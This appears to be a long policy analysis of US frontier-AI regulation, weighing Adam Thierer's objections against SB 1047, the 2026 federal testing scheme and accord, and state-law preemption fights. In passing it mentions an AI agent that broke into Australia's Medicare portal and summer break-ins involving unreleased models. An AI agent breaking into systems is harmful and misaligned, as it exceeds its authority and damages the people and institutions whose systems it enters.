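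The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol with any sensitive parts removed. Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and add suitable safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

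From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. The developer would have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

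This was not licensing, because no official had to approve a model and a developer could file its first statement of compliance up to 30 days after release. An earlier draft came much closer. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis of that draft, stated that the bill created no state licensing regime, but from 2028 developers would have needed a certificate from a private, state-accredited auditor before release.

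The bill also applied to models that a company used internally for anything beyond training and evaluation. It could therefore have covered an agent like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, if the agent's model was large enough. But the 72-hour deadline might not have applied, because it covered only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

### Thierer's objections and the text

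Thierer attacked an early version of SB 1047 in the R Street Institute's *California and Other States Threaten to Derail the AI Revolution*. The table compares his main objections with the California Legislature's draft of April 16, 2024, and the final bill.

| Objection | April draft | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| A new Frontier Model Division would have "sweeping powers" | The division wrote guidance that developers had to implement, but could not approve or block a model | No division; a nine-member board approved regulations and guidance |
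| Developers would face criminal liability | Perjury for false sworn certifications; civil penalties for breaking the bill's safety rules | No perjury penalty |
| The regulator would live on fees it set itself | Yes, up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme | No fees |
| Only the largest companies could afford to comply | No minimum training cost | Only models costing over $100 million to train |
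| Developers would answer for other people's versions of their models | Developers had to prevent critical harm from those versions | Developers had to take reasonable care |

Several of these objections were fair when he made them. The April draft covered any model that could match the performance of one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, much cheaper models would have reached that level, and the law would have applied to smaller companies. By June the bill included the $100 million minimum, which largely resolved this concern.

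Criminal liability under the bill was narrow. A company officer who lied in a sworn certification would have risked prosecution, as is generally true of sworn documents. A column from the magazine Reason, excerpted on R Street's site as *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress*, claims that a developer could face criminal penalties if someone else used its model for nefarious purposes. The April draft contains no such crime. The claim is the columnist's own, but it directly follows a quotation from Thierer and is easy to mistake for his.

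On August 15, after advice from industry, Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty from SB 1047, according to *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024). The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9.

Thierer's objection about other people's versions of a model still applied to the final bill, but less strongly. Under that bill, a company that trained an existing model further became responsible for the new model if it spent more than $10 million and used enough computing power. But the original developer still had duties over unmodified copies and over versions that others had combined with other software. A company that publishes its model's weights has little control over such copies and versions, so the bill might have discouraged companies from publishing weights. Whether that would be a loss depends on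 how dangerous the model is.

His most basic complaint, that the bill regulated hypothetical harms, still fully applied after the amendments, since no AI model had caused a disaster of the kind the bill described. But the standard of proof had changed considerably. Under the April draft, a developer could escape the main duties only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which resembles the strong precautionary principle. The final bill required reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, although the bill applied it before anyone had suffered harm.

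### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

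Like Newsom, Thierer wants rules that depend on how people use AI and worries about curbing innovation. But they disagree about whether to regulate before harm occurs. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that "proactive guardrails" were necessary, and that a California-only approach might well be justified. His complaint about small models even points towards a law covering more developers than SB 1047 did. R Street got the veto it had campaigned for, but Newsom did not accept its case against precautionary regulation. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models.

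Some supporters of the bill doubted the reasons the governor gave in his veto message. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe that Newsom found the bill insufficiently comprehensive, and pointed to the heavy lobbying Newsom had faced. If he is right, the message is poor evidence of why the bill failed, though its criticism of size thresholds still needs an answer. The practical answer is that developers know a model's size and cost before training starts.

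### Federal control of releases in 2026

The next serious talk of licensing came from the Trump administration, which had promised the opposite. In 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the government was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, soon softened this, promising to empower innovators and "not bureaucracy".

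In May the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a few last-minute calls stopped the order, even though it claimed no mandatory authority. On June 2 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government testing of new frontier models before release, aimed at catastrophic cyber risks. Observers disagreed about who had won. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* said it had "crushed the dreams of regulation opponents", while CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* cited it as proof that the people who want faster AI development were still in charge.

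Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as licensing in practice.

Thierer objected at once in comments to Politico, which R Street reposted as *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He warned against "politically unfavored actors" having to pull models off the world market late on a Friday to satisfy people in the administration, and concluded that the government's vetting of models was "not voluntary at all". He was defending Anthropic, which had opposed him in his biggest state fight by cautiously supporting SB 1047.

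The Anthropic case is the best evidence for Thierer's fear of political control and for his belief that light rules grow. A voluntary scheme came to look compulsory in less than two weeks. But the government did this under a broad existing power, without a licensing law or a public test that Anthropic could have tried to pass. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes a commentator who had already complained that the administration was keeping the details of the June scheme classified. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might have protected Anthropic better than no statute did. Thierer could reply that a hostile administration would abuse a licensing agency too, and would have more staff to do it with. Both points are plausible, and the choice between them depends on how far one trusts courts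 to hold an agency to its own rules.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September 2026, goes far beyond SB 1047. According to Thierer and Thielman's R Street Institute response, it would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish certain violations with up to 20 years in prison. It would also require the administration to seek international agreements on AI safety.

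Thierer and Thielman call this authoritarian and warn of damage to growth, national security and free speech. They cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion building AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. They also say it contradicts Sanders's earlier proposals for the public to own half of the leading AI companies and share in their profits, since a pause would shrink those profits.

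The size of the investment shows that a pause would be expensive, but its supporters could accept that. They think superintelligence might kill everyone, and a spending projection has no bearing on whether they are right. The charge of contradiction is also weak, because someone can consistently want less AI and a public share of whatever AI there is. The objections to the open-ended pause and the prison terms are stronger. A government that can extend a pause indefinitely never has to show that the danger persists. This bill does put the burden of proof where Thierer says precaution puts it. His similar description of SB 1047 was much less accurate, at least by August 2024.

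### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on frontier models. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Critics seized on the phrase "morally binding", which CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Earlier that month, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax".

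Thierer does not appear to have published a view on the accord. In form it is close to the soft law he recommends, with private commitments and audits instead of a regulator, though after June he might well ask how voluntary it is. The nearest thing to a view from his camp is from the Cato Institute. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but found that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

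Critics of the pact focus on who sets its terms. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government has since made the promises somewhat firmer. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31. The promises are still not backed by law, and in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

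MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, want binding rules on how companies develop and test models. The summer's break-ins involved models that the companies had not released, and MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The accord's internal controls apply before release, but companies have only promised to follow them.

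## State AI laws and federal preemption

The promises six companies made to the White House are voluntary, but California and New York have passed binding laws on frontier models. Governor Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in 2025. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Thierer thinks states should not write such laws, and since 2024 he has asked Congress to stop them.

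### Preemption, moratoriums and the courts

Under express preemption, Congress passes a statute that specifies which state laws it displaces and usually sets a national rule in their place. A moratorium also needs an act of Congress, but it only stops states from enforcing certain laws for a fixed period, and Congress doesn't have to replace those laws.

The dormant commerce clause applies without any act of Congress. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it unduly. A company that objects to a state law has to sue, and the judge may weigh the burden on interstate trade against the law's local benefits. Thierer doesn't want to wait for these lawsuits, which deal with one law at a time. Congress can also preempt a state law that the courts would have upheld.

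### The moratorium and its defeat

Thierer proposed a "learning period" in the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium* (2024) that would have restrained the federal government as well as the states. Congress would have blocked any new general AI regulator, licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms and "confusing" state laws, with exceptions for areas such as education, insurance and law enforcement. The period was meant to give small firms room to grow while officials learned which problems needed new rules.

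Thierer offered two precedents for a "learning period." A 1998 law stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet access and electronic commerce, and a 2004 law kept federal regulators from burdening the new private human spaceflight industry. The tax law did not concern safety, and the spaceflight law restrained federal officials, not states. Both measures have also lasted much longer than the term "learning period" suggests. Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight moratorium runs until 2028.

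By April 2025 the moratorium was Thierer's second choice. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, filed with a House committee, Thierer (2025) said that Congress would ideally preempt state barriers comprehensively but might not be able to agree on how. He said a pause would avoid that problem.

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium in their budget bill the next month. Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* reproduces the text, which barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, the journalist Gideon Lichfield (2025) pointed out that this went much further than Thierer's original idea, which mainly concerned rules for developers. He explained that the House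 version would also have covered most laws on how people use AI, such as bans on deepfakes in political campaigns. But in one way it did less than Thierer had asked for, because it left the federal government free to regulate.

Under Senate Republicans' version of the moratorium, only states that backed off AI regulation could get certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. According to R Street Institute's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*, Thierer said this condition probably made the moratorium "more palatable under the Byrd rule", which keeps non-budget matters out of budget bills. He wanted a federal framework to follow.

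On June 30, Senator Ted Cruz, who led the push for the moratorium, announced a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had become one of its main critics. They cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights of publicity, which let people control commercial use of their name, image or voice. Thierer supported the deal in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, calling even five years a good start.

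However, the exemptions did not protect a state law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics feared that this condition would cancel the exemptions. Thierer disagreed, and predicted that states would instead abuse the exemptions by passing AI regulation under the guise of general law. The critics probably had the better reading. Thierer doesn't explain what else the condition was for, and a child safety law that made a company redesign its chatbot might easily count as a disproportionate burden.

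Blackburn abandoned the deal that night and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 after four in the morning on July 1 (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted for the amendment after his deal collapsed. But many Republicans did oppose the moratorium, and a majority of the party's governors had written to Congress against it.

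### The September 2025 proposal

Thierer (2025) presented a more detailed plan to a House Judiciary subcommittee on September 18. He said Congress could try another moratorium or preempt specific kinds of state law.

It would first override state rules on frontier models and the laboratories that build them. NIST, the federal standards agency, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would oversee the safety and security of these models, and Congress could give both bodies more authority and funding. Thierer argues that state officials lack the necessary technical expertise and can't see classified intelligence about national security threats.

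Congress would also bar states from requiring developers to carry out audits or impact assessments to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Only the federal government could impose such preventive duties, using existing civil rights standards. For everything else, NIST and CAISI would run a permanent working group of federal and state officials to agree on common standards and definitions, for example in child safety laws.

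States would keep their general laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security, and could use them against anyone who did harm with AI. They would also continue to decide how police, schools and election officials use AI. Thierer accepts that Congress might add "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements or "tailored liability rules".

This plan is much narrower than the House moratorium, and the argument for federal control is strongest for frontier models. A model that could help someone build a weapon is as dangerous in Ohio as in California, and it makes little sense for 50 governments to test it separately. The plan's weakness is that Thierer would remove the state rules first, while the federal ones are only a possibility. A few months earlier, in *1,000 AI Bills*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) had called the details of any federal rules "secondary" to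 taking these powers away from the states. If Congress passed the preemption and then failed to agree on anything else, developers' state duties would end with no federal duties to replace them.

Thierer's distinction between developing AI and using it is also hard to apply to some laws. For example, a state might forbid chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. That law would address a harmful use, but a company could comply only by changing the chatbot's design. A working group on child safety may produce a common definition, but it wouldn't settle which government has final authority.

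### Pork, trucks and model training

In February 2026 Thierer and Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, set out the constitutional argument in an article that the R Street Institute also posted. The article contrasts two Supreme Court decisions. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in too little space, including pigs raised in other states. Producers could raise some pigs to California's standard and the rest as before. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Court struck down an Iowa law that kept 65-foot trucks off the state's roads, because the trucks were part of a national network.

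Frazier and Thierer think AI is like the trucks. They write that training a frontier model is so expensive that even the richest laboratories can't afford "to train a model subject to two standards", and that a small change in training may alter how the model behaves for everyone. They cite Thierer's September testimony for the expense, but his written statement doesn't discuss training costs.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't demand incompatible behaviour from the same model. Frazier and Thierer themselves describe the two laws as requiring disclosures, risk assessments and transparency, so a company can train one model and send documents about it to both states. The argument would be a serious objection to two state laws that did make incompatible demands, though even then a developer might be able to train one model and add filters or instructions for users in a particular state.

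The duplicated paperwork is still a burden, and it could grow if more states copied the laws with small variations. Thierer's objection was stronger in May 2025, when the RAISE bill would have required a yearly outside audit. He and Frazier warned then that several such laws could leave laboratories looking for different auditors to apply different standards. They acknowledge that the versions California and New York eventually passed were more moderate.

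*Kassel* is also of limited help in challenging state AI laws, because Iowa lost partly for lack of persuasive evidence that the longer trucks were more dangerous. In the pork case, the Court held that a state law is not invalid simply because it affects business in other states. A company suing over SB 53 would therefore have to show a heavy burden on interstate trade, and a duty to publish safety information is unlikely to impose one.

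Thierer also complains that companies everywhere end up obeying the strictest large state. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, boasted that the RAISE Act set the "national standard". But if every company follows one state's rule, each has one standard to meet instead of 50. The remaining problem is democratic, since people in Texas never voted for the legislators in Albany. National disclosure duties would solve that problem. Frazier and Thierer come close to proposing them when they write that Congress could "easily federalize those standards", but they would have CAISI issue "similar guidelines", which may not be binding.

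### How large is the patchwork?

Legislators proposed more than 1,200 AI laws in 2025 and passed more than 180, according to the February article. About 15% of the proposals therefore became law, an average of fewer than four per state. Companies only have to comply with the laws that pass, although the number of proposals is more alarming.

Many of the laws put no burden on private developers. When the count of bills stood at 1,000, Frazier and Thierer praised several kinds, including studies of how government uses AI and Montana's law protecting a right to use computing resources. Lichfield looked through the National Conference of State Legislatures' database and concluded that laws constraining developers were "a tiny minority". Neither he nor Frazier and Thierer give a count. The patchwork argument depends on how many enacted laws put conflicting duties on the same company, and neither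 side has produced that number.

Inconsistent definitions give Thierer a better argument. State bills differ on what counts as AI, a "high-risk" system or a "consequential decision", so a small company selling hiring software in 20 states might have to pay lawyers to check 20 definitions. A federal working group could help reconcile them, but states can also coordinate by themselves. Legislators from more than 45 states have worked together on a uniform AI discrimination law, although Thierer dislikes what they wrote. In 2024, he himself proposed agreements between states as a fallback if Congress could not act.

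### Colorado's law

Thierer's main example of a costly state law is Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. It covered high-risk AI systems used in important decisions about people, such as hiring. Developers and the businesses using these systems had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* also lists yearly impact assessments, risk management programmes and notifying the attorney general of discrimination among the law's requirements. When he signed the bill, Polis warned that it would create "a complex compliance regime", and he asked Congress to preempt such laws.

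The law never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that legislators delayed it until June 30, 2026, and that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), Polis signed a replacement, SB 189, on May 14. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), notes that the new law starts on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI, which Elon Musk founded, delays it.

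SB 189 drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk programmes. It keeps duties to disclose information and maintain records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. But parts of it are stricter. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), it extends to financial and healthcare organisations, and developers and their customers can no longer use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination. Goodwin expects that the threat of liability may lead companies to adopt the safeguards that the legislature made optional. If so, the after-the-fact approach that Thierer prefers has much the same kind of compliance costs as precautionary rules.

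No one ever had to comply with the 2024 law, so no one can measure what compliance would have cost. In his September statement, Thierer calls the law costly but gives no figure. The two years of uncertainty were a real burden, though, and the uncertainty hasn't ended. In October 2026, business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about the attorney general's draft rules and the short time left to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

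Colorado's retreat supports Thierer's view that the original law was badly designed. It's weaker evidence for preemption, because the state itself replaced the law, under pressure from critics and a court, before anyone had to follow it.

### The case for state laws

Opponents of preemption argue that states have acted while Congress has not. Blackburn told the Senate that states were the ones protecting children online and performers whose voices AI can copy. Cantwell cited state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Megan Garcia, one of the parents who lobbied senators, wrote that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity". She had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

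Thierer replies that general laws would survive. In his contribution to *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, he adds that states could still pass new rules if they were technology-neutral, meaning they applied to conduct whether or not it involved AI. He has a point about Garcia, since a lawsuit like hers can rely on ordinary liability law. But her case also shows that this remedy is limited, because it comes after a death. The remedy would be weaker still if Congress extended Section 230 to AI, as Thierer wanted in 2024.

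Technology-neutral drafting works for some laws and not others. Tennessee has a law against cloning musicians' voices with AI. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* describes the argument, made by opponents of a federal freeze, that a freeze might have prevented this law. Tennessee could probably have banned unauthorised imitations without mentioning AI, but a law requiring tests of frontier models would have to mention it.

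Lichfield objects that a pause for a "learning period" would teach legislators less about which AI rules work than letting 50 states try different ones. This is awkward for Thierer, who generally prefers many small experiments to a central authority that tries to foresee everything. He answers that states are no longer laboratories when one or two large ones impose their rules on the whole country. That is a good answer for rules on frontier developers, who sell the same model everywhere, but not for a rule on how Illinois employers may use hiring software, because employers in Indiana remain free to do something else.

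### Bargaining over preemption in 2026

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order calling for a national AI framework that would leave some matters to the states, including their own use of AI and local decisions about data centres. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and a federal agency can override one only with powers that Congress has given it. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that one of the administration's proposals, in July 2026, singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

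In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework, and Blackburn released a draft bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes Thierer attacking her draft for its "countless new mandates" and open-ended liability, and saying that it even raised the possibility of nationalising AI laboratories. Nine months earlier he had supported the compromise that bore her name. A federal AI law could be stricter than the state laws Thierer wants it to replace.

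In June, two House members released a draft bill that was closer to Thierer's own plan. They were Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

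| Proposal | Limits on states | Duration | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | No enforcement of laws regulating AI | 10 years | None |
| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Similar limits tied to federal subsidies, with exemptions such as child safety | 5 years | None |
| Thierer's plan, September 2025 | No rules on frontier models; no audits or impact assessments to prevent bias | No end date | Oversight by CAISI; possible transparency or liability rules |
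| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | No laws targeting model development | 3 years | Duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks |

A week after that draft appeared, R Street's Withrow and Thierer rejected the rumoured deal to trade preemption for online safety bills. The bills were thought to include the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms guard against harms such as anxiety in young users, and a bill making app stores verify every user's age. Besides objecting on free-speech grounds, Withrow and Thierer feared "Swiss cheese" preemption, with so many exceptions that existing state laws would stay in force while Congress added federal minimums. Thierer wants federal law to be a ceiling that states can't exceed. A federal floor would add to the rules companies must follow.

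The midterms have made a federal ceiling on state AI laws less likely. Thierer expects the Democratic Congress to spend more time on investigations and subpoenas than on working with the White House. In the R Street Institute's post-election article, he said that local moratoriums on data centres would become more onerous. He also thinks the growing patchwork of rules threatens open-source AI, whose developers often can't afford lawyers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, is less sure that Congress will stay out of AI regulation, and thinks the election won't end the patchwork but could still bring a federal standard. If Democrats write that standard as a floor, developers could face new federal duties as well as the state laws Thierer has spent more than two years trying to stop.
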